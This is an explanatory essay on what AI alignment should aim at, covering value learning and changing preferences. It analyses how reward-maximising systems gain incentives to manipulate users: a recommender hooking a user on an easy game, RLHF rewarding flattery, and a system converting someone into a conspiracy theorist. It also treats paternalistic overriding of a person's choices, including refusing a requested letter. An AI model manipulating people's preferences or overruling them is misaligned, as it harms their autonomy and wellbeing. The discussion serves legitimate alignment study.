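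He thinks the underlying mistake is to judge a future good whenever it contains what the people in it want. If people really judged futures that way, they would ask to be modified to want something easy to get. Readers of *Morality as Fixed Computation* pointed out that some people do something similar. Ascetics train themselves to want less, and many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that these people change their views about means but keep their deeper goals. That fits the juice drinkers, who presumably want to be healthy, but an ascetic may come to value simplicity for its own sake. So people can have good reasons to change what they want, but the ease of satisfying the new wants isn't always one of them.

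### A calculator with a fixed question

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first calculates the sum. The second calculates what it will itself display, so any answer it gives is correct, even 7. Yudkowsky thinks people asking what is right resemble the first calculator, but an AI told to do what they want treats them like the second.

Yudkowsky's proposed repair is to have the AI answer the question people are already asking. They can't write this question down, because it is extremely complicated and they have little insight into their own minds. The AI would have to find the question in their minds, as an engineer might study a calculator's transistors to learn what it computes. But the AI's goal can't simply be to answer whatever question the calculator is built to answer, since it could then rewire the calculator for an easy one. Yudkowsky doesn't explain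 how to write the goal correctly.

In the theory of extrapolated volition, a person's starting point determines what question she is asking when she asks what is "right". Yudkowsky gives "What will save my people?" and "How can we all have more fun?" as examples of what that question includes.

Philosophers would call one reading of this rigidifying, which means tying a word or a target to people's attitudes as they actually are at a stated time. If someone uses Ana's current address to pick out a house, they have still picked out that house after Ana moves. Similarly, a speaker's actual values determine what "right" refers to, such as people's safety and happiness, and the word keeps referring to those things whatever she later wants. Making the programmer love iron would therefore not make it right to produce iron.

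A problem with this reading is that two people would mean different things by "right" if they started with different values and no argument could ever bring them together. They would seem to disagree about abortion, for example, but each could be correct about a different question. Yudkowsky can reply that humans share enough for most moral disagreements to be real, though this depends on how similar people's starting values are.

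### Choosing the date

The philosopher Toby Ord summarised Yudkowsky's view as the claim that a person should do whatever she would attempt if fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary, and Ord asked where the fixed question comes from and whether it must be tied to a particular time. If a person's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she mistaken either before or after it? The answer might also depend on whether she changed because she learned something.

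In the earlier notation, fixing the date replaces d with d₀, a person's desires on that date:

T = F(d₀, c, h, w)

Ana's later desires no longer affect the target, but d₀ still does. If engineers fix a desire-only target for her today, the office job scores 8 and music scores 2, even if she longs to play tomorrow. If she had Bea's desires today, the scores would be 2 and 8. To manipulate the target, someone would have to influence Ana before it is fixed, and the system would then protect the result.

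A fixed date also makes it harder to correct mistakes. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined that villains had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, and asked whether an AI should restore people's old preferences or adopt the new ones. Another reader wanted the old ones restored and wouldn't take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. The reply was that a visitor from 1800 might refuse to listen to arguments against slavery for the same reason. Extrapolating the visitor's values could correct his acceptance of slavery if those values already gave some basis for objecting to it, but otherwise the target would keep the error.

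David Lewis, whose theory ties value to what people are disposed to value under ideal conditions, doubted that rigidifying removes the worry that motivates it, and thought it mainly makes that worry harder to express. People disposed to value seasickness could follow the same rule as everyone else, tying the word "value" to their own actual dispositions, and they would speak truly in saying that seasickness is a value. Similarly, a programmer who already loved iron could set today as the reference date and have a target just as secure as anyone else's.

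Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a paper for the same symposium as Lewis's, makes a similar point about justice. A person who cares about justice may dislike the selfish person she could have been, but that selfish person would also dislike her for caring about anyone else. Smith thinks her attitude is no less arbitrary for being the one she actually has. He compares this attitude with his own distaste for people who constantly grin, which he would consider getting rid of if someone gave him a way to do it and a reason.

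Smith would look for a justification in principles of reason, such as the principle that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things being equal. If such principles exist, a system could use them to criticise the values people had on the chosen date. Lewis didn't think it would help to count a concern for genuine values as part of rationality.

Their doubts are about whether the starting values deserve their authority. Rigidifying can still be useful to an engineer because it removes one incentive to manipulate people after the date.

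### Reward functions that move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a mathematical model of these choices. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Their extension, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, also represents the person doing the scoring:

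M = ⟨S, Θ, A, 𝒯, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states θ the person could have, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule 𝒯 gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the system's action. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can get a different reward after the person changes.

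If one policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best according to every reward function a person could come to have, the choice is easy. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which reward functions count. Their example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first step of this at −100, but after his conversion he scores each further step at 100. If the system adds up his scores as they occur, converting him gives a higher total from the third step onwards. The same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't determine which influence is legitimate.

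Suppose an assistant has two evenings to spend on Ana. It can find her a novel each evening, and she values each novel at 3. Or it can spend the first evening getting her hooked on a simple number game, which is worth 0 to her, and supply the game on the second evening, when she values it at 10. Ana values the game at 0 before she is hooked, and afterward she values both novels and the evening that changed her at 0.

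| What the assistant does | Initial reward function | Moment by moment | Final reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the present want | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Instils the easy want | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The novels score higher under the initial function, and the game scores higher under the other two. Those two can also differ. Suppose Ana dislikes the first evening's manipulation at the time (−5) but later looks back on it fondly (5). The game then totals 5 moment by moment, which is less than the 6 for novels, but 15 under her final function.

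Her dislike only delays the manipulation. Over N evenings, if the first one costs her k points, the game wins moment by moment when

10(N − 1) − k > 3N, or N > (10 + k) / 7

With k at 5, the game wins from the third evening, and even with k at 100 it wins from the sixteenth. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that adds up rewards moment by moment has an incentive to cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

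Planning only one step ahead is only a partial solution. Clickbait can be the best choice for a system that considers only the next click, even though it later erodes users' trust. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, but it would also benefit from slower ways of influencing users.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Ana's original two evenings, assuming that doing nothing scores 0 and does not change what she wants.

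| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Choice for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Ana's at the start | Novels | Can lock in her starting wants |
| Real-time reward | Ana's at each moment | Game | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end | Game | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Natural shifts | What Ana's would have been without the system | Novels | Gives up on improving that path |
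| Constrained real-time | Ana's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Novels | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Ana's now, for the next step only | Novels | Misses delayed harms |
| Privileged reward | One function chosen as correct | Depends on the function | Someone must justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every function Ana could come to have | Either | May allow only inaction |

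ParetoUD requires a policy that scores at least as high as inaction under every possible reward function, and that can't be improved under one function without getting worse under another. It allows the game here only because the original Ana is indifferent to being hooked. If she minded at all, it would rule the game out. Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition as similar to a privileged reward, because it evaluates everything from one chosen standpoint.

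Several of these objectives have rough counterparts in existing AI systems. Recommender systems that learn from clicks add up users' reactions as they occur. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers after reading them. This is closer to the final reward, and it can reward flattery. An engineer who learns a person's preferences once and then trains a system on them is using something like the initial reward.

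The initial reward is the closest to a rigidified target, but Carroll and colleagues show that a system maximising it may still change what people want. They adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises Derek's initial reward function encourages him to become a poet. His preferences then change and he scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. Similarly, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the initial reward is fixed and later recovers, the system will try to make him one again.

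### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue against fixing the target to people's preferences at any one moment. People have short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity, and more abstract values, all of which can change and conflict. Preferences also form partly through people's interactions with other people and with technology, so a system helps create the signals it learns from. Kanwal and Tran therefore want alignment to govern how a person's preferences develop.

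Their system aims at the person's true experienced well-being over the whole period, which includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. It can only estimate this, and five requirements limit how it may pursue the estimate:

- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- Reflective endorsement: she should not regret the path too much when she looks back from the end of it.
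- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her more mistaken about the facts that her preferences depend on.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her future options open.

Some of these requirements would do little to protect Ana from the number game. Once hooked, she may endorse what happened, since she would judge it by her new preferences. A single consuming desire may leave her with fewer inner conflicts, and she may have no false beliefs about the game. Keeping her options open would help only while the system was unsure what she wanted.

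Bounded influence offers more protection. Kanwal and Tran cap both the distance from the baseline at each step and the sum of those distances. If Ana's rating of the job fell from 8 to 2 and her rating of music rose from 2 to 8, the distance would be 12 points. But it would also be 12 if a bullying agent had pushed a contented musician's ratings from 2 for the job and 8 for music to 8 and 2, so distance doesn't measure whether a change was good for the person.

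The choice of baseline can supply some of what distance leaves out. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a path of addiction or violence. Choosing the baseline to suit the case seems more practical than ParetoUD, which they expect would often recommend doing nothing. However, choosing a suitable baseline already requires some idea of what is good for the person, and so does estimating objective flourishing, as the system is supposed to do.

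### Changing the constitution

A target based on a person's constitution gives a system no reason to change her desires merely to make them easier to satisfy, but it may give the system a reason to change her constitution instead. On the capacity-only target, music scores 9 for Ana and the office job scores 5. If a system altered her temperament so that filing absorbed her completely, the job might score 10. The system would then have raised the score of her best option by changing what suits her.

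A cure for Cleo has the same form. Music scores 1 for her and the job scores 5. Treatment that restored her sense of pitch and the use of her fingers could raise music to 9, raising the score of her best option from 5 to 9. Most people would welcome Cleo's treatment and recoil from Ana's, but an AI would recommend both if its target used whatever constitution each woman ends up with.

Fixing the constitution at today's date would remove the system's reason to alter Ana. But music would then still count as a 1 for Cleo after she had recovered, so her return to it would not count as a gain. A target fixed to a newborn's constitution would be even worse, because it would still favor milk and warmth when the person was an adult.

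The theories of a person's good differ in how far a system could exploit them:

- A hedonist target is very exposed, because a system could alter people so that almost anything gave them pleasure.
- Kraut's theory has some protection if the standard comes from the species. Altering Ana alone wouldn't change what is good for human beings, though altering everyone might.
- An objective list stays the same when a person changes. A system could still make its goods easier to get, for instance by making her able to befriend almost anyone, but that might be a real benefit.
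- Theories based on the capacity to value and act count against any change that destroys that capacity. They have less to say about a change that leaves it intact and makes filing delightful.

Illness already changes people's constitutions without AI. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) considers people in the later stages of dementia who have lost touch with things that used to matter to them, and asks whether others should still consider their former values. If only the present constitution counted, damaging a person could lower the standard for judging how she was doing. Her history gives a reason to count some changes as losses even when she no longer misses anything. But history can't settle every case, since Cleo's years of illness are also part of her history.

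### Learning from parents

Ammann's *1. Premise one* (2023) begins a series on value change with the premise that people's values are malleable. The second premise is that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. Parents constantly have to make this distinction, because they can't avoid influencing what their children will come to want, and a small child has no settled preferences for them to follow.

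Rosati approaches the formation of preferences through the example of good parents, who raise a child to become an autonomous adult and pay attention to what suits that particular child. This fits her view that a person's pursuits should suit the person rather than the reverse. Parents who push a shy, musical boy into competitive sport because they enjoy watching it are fitting him to the sport, even if he eventually learns to like it.

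The change to Ana fails this standard if the system chose filing first and then altered her to suit it. Cleo's treatment does better because it restores powers she can use in many ways and doesn't commit her to a career. A parent's influence should also leave the child increasingly able to question it. A system that made Ana love filing and left her unable to reconsider would fail this requirement too.

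The comparison with parents has limits. Ana already directs her own life, so a system needs her informed agreement to changes that a parent could make for a child. Her agreement isn't enough if the system has first arranged for her to give it. Friends, teachers and the child's own stubbornness also limit an ordinary parent's influence, while a very capable system might meet no effective resistance. No upbringing is neutral. Parents who encourage music and parents who encourage sport may both raise independent adults with good lives. Rosati's standards seem to allow both upbringings but don't settle how a system should choose between them.

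### Choosing what to value

In *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, Shogenji (2025) considers how a person should shape her own future values. He defends concurrent dual subjectivism, the view that someone's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of match the conditions she values at that time. On this view, an AI couldn't make Ana better off by convincing her that she had an audience when she didn't, because nobody can be aware of something false.

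Pursuing something can make a person stop valuing it. Shogenji's example is someone who can become a modestly successful musician or live in idle comfort, and who currently values both lives equally. If he becomes a musician, he comes to value music more, with the encouragement of like-minded people. If he chooses idleness, he gradually becomes bored, but he may still prefer it to music because living that way has also made him dislike discipline.

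Shogenji resolves this by separating observed well-being, in which another life is judged by the values a person has now, from simulated well-being, in which each life is judged by the values the person would have while living it. The scores below are invented.

| Values used to judge | The musician's life | The idle life |
|---|---|---|
| The musician's | 9 | 2 |
| The idler's | 3 | 5 |

If the person judges both lives by his current values, each row has a different winner. Simulated well-being instead compares the 9 in the first row with the 5 in the second. Someone with full information would make that comparison the same way whichever life he was living, so the musician and the idler would agree that the musician's life is better.

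The method gives a clear reason to avoid values whose pursuit predictably leads to dissatisfaction. It could also guide a system, and Shogenji suggests that an AI program might one day act as an informed adviser. But if a third life consisted of the number game, and a person living it would always value it at 10, simulated well-being would favour that life over the musician's, which is valued at 9. Shogenji can reply that most easy pleasures grow boring, as idleness does, but a system that could change people's values might also be able to prevent the boredom.

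A desire theorist might take the example to show only that people underrate contentment. Anyone who thinks the game would be a loss for Ana needs a standard besides how much she would value her life while living it. Rosati's emphasis on fit provides one, as does a list of goods that includes friendship and achievement. A cautious system could combine these ideas by refusing to help with changes people would regret and requiring independent reasons for changes they would be sure to approve of afterwards.

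### People who do not exist yet

A system that changes Ana can compare the result with the person she was. But if it affects who comes into existence, there may be no earlier person for the target to refer to, and so no desires, constitution or history to put into F.

Suppose 100 people have lives worth 6 points each. A system could use some of their resources to create 1,000 people who want only iron and have plenty of it. On a theory that counts satisfied desires, each new life is worth 10, while each existing life drops to 5. If the system's target is the total good of everyone who will ever exist, it should create the new people, because the total rises from 600 to 10,500. This is the programmer's problem again, except that the system creates people whose desires are easy to satisfy instead of changing the desires of existing people.

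Counting only people who already exist avoids this result, since their total falls from 600 to 500. But the same target would allow the system to create 1,000 people in constant agony if doing so slightly benefited the existing population. CEV, which starts from people now alive, would rule that out only if those people came to care about such suffering.

A third option is to count a miserable life as a reason against creating someone without counting a happy life as a reason in favour. This fits the idea of "good for" quite well, because a life of agony is bad for the person living it, while nobody misses out if a happy person is never created. The system would then have no reason to create the iron-lovers for their own sake, but it would have to care for anyone it did create.

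The difficulty arises when a choice determines which happy people will exist. Like the two energy policies that raised a problem for Korsgaard, two plans for a new town might lead to different residents, with lives worth 8 under the first plan and 2 under the second. Nearly everyone would choose the first, but a target that compares only how each person would fare would rank the plans equally, since no resident would exist under both. It would rank the first plan higher if the target were instead for the town's residents, whoever they turn out to be, to live well. The target would still consist of what is good for people, but it would no longer depend on which people they were.

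The system would also have to decide what the new residents would be like. Parents' standards still give some guidance, since the system could make people who can question their upbringing and choose among many ways of life. But it couldn't ask which nature would suit them before they had one. If it made someone who loved iron and could never want anything else, a desire theorist would find nothing missing from her life, while a list theorist would say it lacked friendship.

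## How a system could learn each kind of target

An AI system can't directly observe a person's good, whatever that good consists of. It has to infer the target from what the person does, what they say and how they react to its suggestions. AI researchers call this value learning.

Two methods are common. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, while reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's comparisons of a model's answers. Either way, the learner needs a model of how wants lead to choices. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. It assumes that people tend to choose what they want more, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. For two options,

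P(job) / P(music) = exp(β × (U_job − U_music))

U is how much Ana wants an option, and β is how closely her choices follow her wants. Suppose that three times out of four she takes an extra office shift instead of an evening of chamber music. The odds are 3 to 1, so β times the difference in U is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If β is 1, she wants the shift 1.1 points more than the music, and if β is 0.1, she wants it 11 points more. Her choices also fit a β of −1, in which case she wants the music 1.1 points more but usually picks the shift. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β isn't negative.

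Asking Ana what she values helps, but what people say and what they do often differ. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that circumstances can stop people from acting on their values, and that people may be trading one value off against another. Ana may say she loves music but take a work shift because the rent is due.

### Wants as evidence of something else

If the target consists of Ana's desires, the learner has finished once it knows what she wants. If something else makes music good for her, her wants are still useful evidence, because she remembers things nobody else can observe, such as how her last year of touring felt. But the learner then also needs a model of how people's wants relate to what is good for them.

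Suppose a system starts out thinking it equally likely that a return to music would or wouldn't be good for Ana. Among people like her, 60% of those whom music would benefit want to play, and so do 20% of the others. Ana doesn't want to, so the probability that music would be good for her falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

If she had wanted to play, the probability that playing suited her would have risen to 3/4. But if she had first met a persuader who could make 90% of people want to play, whether or not it suited them, the probability would have stayed at 1/2 even if she wanted to play. A system that understood this would gain nothing by persuading her itself.

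A system can get the 60% and the 20% only if somebody has already judged whether music was good for other people, and data about wants alone can't supply those judgements. Even with a list of goods, a system can't find out whether Ana has friends without finding out whom she cares about.

### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes much deeper than an unknown β. They give the learner every advantage. It knows the person's surroundings perfectly, and it knows her policy, π, which is what she would do in every situation. They then divide the person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all her biases. An explanation fits her behaviour if

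p(R) = π

For any reward function whatever, some planner makes this equation true. Here are three explanations of Ana's taking the job.

| Explanation | Reward for job / music | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 / 0 | She takes the higher reward | Protecting her job |
| Perfectly anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 / 0 | She takes the lower reward | Getting her out of the office |
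| Indifferent, with a fixed policy | 0 / 0 | She takes the job whatever the rewards are | Nothing |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the same three explanations can be built for the rest of her behaviour. This makes the problem worse than some better-known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, such as whether every reward should be doubled, which doesn't affect her order of preference. A mistake here could also have very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result about regret, the gap between how well a system does and how well it could have done. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

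When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to generate π. The indifferent explanation adds little more than an instruction to ignore rewards, and the rational one in the table adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does. The anti-rational one is the rational one with two minus signs added. All three are therefore close to the shortest explanation possible.

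A believable account of Ana would probably be longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and an account of someone's mistakes would have to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone who already knew the right explanation could invent a language in which it was one character long. Even if the conjecture is false, reversing the signs of the correct planner and the correct reward function gives an explanation that is about as simple but leads to the opposite recommendations.

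People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation. They compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

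Nobody seriously thinks that Ana is perfectly anti-rational, but the same gap appears in cases that are difficult to judge. Suppose Ana turns down music partly because she is exhausted. Exhaustion could be distorting her choice or giving her a good reason for it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a system that accepts the first will try to change her mind.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

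If the learner assumes that people are nearly rational, it will avoid the absurd explanations but mistake systematic errors for wants. If someone keeps meaning to save but keeps spending, the learner will infer that they want no savings. Researchers have therefore added particular biases to their models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and don't mind risk, but there is evidence that people are often sensitive to risk and discount hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter might take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30.

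Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of biases may leave out an important one. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases and wants together, but then it is again hard to tell the two apart unless something limits the kinds of mistake people can make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A system that assumed this would treat Ana's failure to research every orchestra in the country as a reasonable way to save effort, not as a sign of indifference.

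Most methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption. Someone in her first month at an office is still finding out what office life is like, so her early choices reveal less about her preferences than her later ones.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can detect a person's bias by watching them choose repeatedly and learn from the results. If the person misperceives results in a constant way, the observer may be unable to detect it. For example, if a restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time but Ana recognises only three in four of the good meals, she will behave exactly like an unbiased customer of a restaurant whose meals are good 60% of the time.

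Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can intervene. A person with this bias discounts a bad result because she expected a good one. If the observer arranges a long enough run of failures, an unbiased person gives up on the option and a biased one carries on. This helps, but it doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since the observer assumes from the start that both kinds of person are trying to do well. The test could also be unpleasant for the person. An assistant that secretly spoiled Ana's rehearsals to see when she gave up would be harming her to learn what is good for her.

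Evidence about a person's internal decision process might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice, who decides to stay in a hand against Bob. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and stays in when the chance is low, she wants to flatter him. For a human Alice, though, researchers would first have to work out which brain activity represents the chance of winning.

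### The same patients on a different day

Even a good model of people's mistakes has to account for people who give different answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with moral judgements. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

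The study had up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, with up to three days between sessions. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new random order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

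On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and more often when the features conflicted. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature in each session by fitting a simple model to their answers. The further apart two sessions were, the less the fitted models agreed, although the correlation was weak. For 153 participants, both the answers and the fitted models were relatively unstable. AI models trained to predict these participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were relatively stable in both respects.

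A judgement can be stable without being right, so stability alone isn't enough reason for a system to trust it. For example, someone who always rejects the patient with a criminal record is perfectly consistent. Taking longer wasn't a sign of reliability either, since slower participants were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

The study also can't show whether earlier or later judgements deserve more trust. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of what they think, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence. The choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Keswani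 and others have since argued for "cognitive alignment", in which a system also matches how a person weighs the factors in a decision.

The participants were members of the public who spent a few days judging who should get a kidney in hypothetical cases, not what would be good for themselves. The percentages may not carry over to a choice like Ana's. But the study shows that a single round of questions can give a misleading picture of someone's views, especially on hard cases.

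### What could reveal a mistake

The three main alternatives to present desires call for different data and different assumptions.

| Target | Data that bear on it | Assumption the learner needs | How a mistake could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Choices before and after people learn a fact, and their later regrets | Which facts, presented in which way, improve a preference | She learns the fact and her preference doesn't change as predicted |
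| Extrapolated volition | How views change through long discussion, in different groups | Which changes count as growth, and when to stop | She rejects the result after someone explains each step |
| A person's good | Her health, moods and relationships, and how similar people fared | Which things are good for people, and how much each counts | She does badly, or names something the measures leave out |

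Informed preferences are the easiest to check, at least one fact at a time. If a system predicts that Ana would choose music on learning that the local orchestra now pays a steady wage, it can tell her about the wage and see whether she does. *Position*, the 2026 paper proposing that some requirements should not depend on what anyone wants, mentions the related method of asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. It describes this as a partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can influence their answers. No such test can check what someone would prefer if they knew all the facts, because nobody ever will.

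Researchers could test part of an extrapolation against history. They could give a system the diaries that 1,000 people kept twenty years ago and have it predict those people's present opinions. Success would show that the system can forecast how people change. But people sometimes become more cynical or more set in their ways, so somebody would still have to judge which changes were improvements. Ana would also find it hard to contest the result. If she objected that she doesn't want what her extrapolated self wants, that wouldn't show the extrapolation was wrong, because the system could have predicted that her present self would disagree.

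A system learning a person's good can be wrong about the facts or about the theory of what is good for them. It may predict that Ana will enjoy rehearsing, and a month's trial may prove it wrong. But suppose it gives great weight to achievement, and she says that achievement matters much less than having her evenings free. No experiment can settle that disagreement, so people have to argue about it. If the system treats her objection only as evidence that she is confused, nobody will be able to correct it. An objectivist has good reason to worry about this, because if Ana can be wrong about her own good, the people who wrote the list of goods can be wrong about it too.

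### Roles, flourishing and a floor

Three recent proposals would have AI systems do something other than satisfy preferences. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to write a letter turning down an audition.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. If someone asks for a letter turning down an audition, an AI careers adviser might have to ask why before writing it, whereas an AI secretary might just write it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer standards to preferences partly because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and because preferences change and conflict across contexts.

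This proposal ties the system to persons through both the people who agree on the standards and the person the role serves. If Ana and Bea swapped desires, the adviser's standards would stay the same, but the letter would change. The standards still depend on what the negotiators want or will accept, so different negotiators might produce different ones. The proposal doesn't need a theory of what is good for Ana, although an adviser that took its role seriously would need some idea of it.

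*Position* objects that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* says of a similar proposal that relying on a fair process moves the difficulty to defining fairness. Li adds that, in practice, communities would have to discuss and state their values, and those without good institutions for this might end up with worse systems. These are reasons to design the negotiations carefully, but they don't show that designers would do better by deciding alone.

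*Positive Alignment* proposes systems that stay safe and also support flourishing. Human flourishing includes physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. The proposal also covers ecological flourishing, so its target is not limited to what is good for persons. It calls for human flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what a system should pursue for them. Some may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others may want one that supports their long-term development.

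Under this proposal, the reply to Ana depends on which kind of assistant she has chosen. If she chose one that follows instructions, it writes the letter. If she asked for help in living up to her long-term aims, it might first remind her of something she said about music last year. This respects her, but it gives her desires a large part in determining the target, especially those about what kind of person to become. Someone raised to expect little might form a very modest idea of flourishing. The proposal rejects the view that a system should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate, so it needs some standard, not set by her, for judging her idea of flourishing.

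*Position* instead sets minimum requirements. The system's objective is competence, which means understanding the situation and solving the user's actual problem. It must also be factually accurate, honest and lawful, and it can't violate these constraints to get a better outcome. Systems that meet the requirements can still adapt to different cultures and to reasonable disagreements, such as whether to favor growth or conservation. *Position* argues that each requirement has a standard outside people's preferences. For example, accuracy is judged against the facts, and honesty against what the system itself represents as true.

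The floor wouldn't change if Ana and Bea swapped desires, but little in it is specific to either of them. The assistant would write Ana a good letter and wouldn't pretend that another audition was likely if it wasn't. The user sets the goal that the assistant must pursue competently, so the part of the proposal that is specific to Ana comes from her present aims. The paper defends the floor as a set of preconditions for achieving almost any goal, which makes it useful to persons but doesn't make it an account of their good.

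This leaves out a principle needed to protect children. *Position* cites an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and it warns against systems that would go along with this view wherever it is common. It also notes that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring a system to be lawful doesn't rule out helping with it there. Requiring competence doesn't rule it out either, because a competent system takes its goal from the parent. An accurate system must tell the parent that the punishment is harmful, but it doesn't count that harm as a reason against helping unless it also holds that the child's good matters even when the user isn't asking about it.

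### Overruling someone for her own good

Any target that can differ from what Ana asks for invites the objection that the system will be paternalistic and overrule her for her own good. Telling her that the orchestra now pays better doesn't overrule her. Refusing to write the letter overrules her mildly, and accepting the audition in her name overrules her seriously.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a formal model in which a system overrides someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own way of choosing serves that function badly. The model doesn't treat any situation as the natural default, so leaving Ana with her ordinary biases would also count as overriding her reward function. A value learner that aimed to serve that function as well as possible would take decisions away from her whenever she chose imperfectly. They admit that the model doesn't yet capture mental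 integrity or self-determination.

Uncertainty can make things worse. Suppose that leaving Ana alone is worth 10, and that a system could instead make her pursue filing. It is 99% sure that her real reward function would stay the same, in which case the result is worth 5. But it gives a 1% chance to filing's having become what she really wants, and it could supply so much filing that this would be worth 1,000. The expected value of overriding her is

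0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95

So the system overrides her, although it is nearly certain that this is bad for her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

One reply to paternalism is that living by her own choices is itself good for Ana. In the earlier example that gave 3 extra points to whichever option she wanted more, the job scored 8 and music 9, so a system might push her towards music to gain 1 point. But if the pressure spoiled her enjoyment of playing and took 2 points off music, the job would score higher, by 8 to 7. Rosati's view that an adult's good partly consists in actively pursuing a way of life suggests that such losses would be common. Even so, a good that a system weighs against others can always be outweighed, and if music scored 15, the system would still push Ana towards it.

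The other reply treats autonomy as a constraint. The system may inform Ana, and argue with her if she is willing, but it may not overrule her about her own life, however much better off she would be. Some people defend this constraint by saying that the system may be wrong about what is good for her. That is a serious point, because behaviour alone can't separate her wants from her mistakes, but it weakens as the system becomes better informed. Another defence is that Ana's life is hers to run, which applies even when the system is right. This seems the better defence, because people resent being managed even by someone who turns out to be right.

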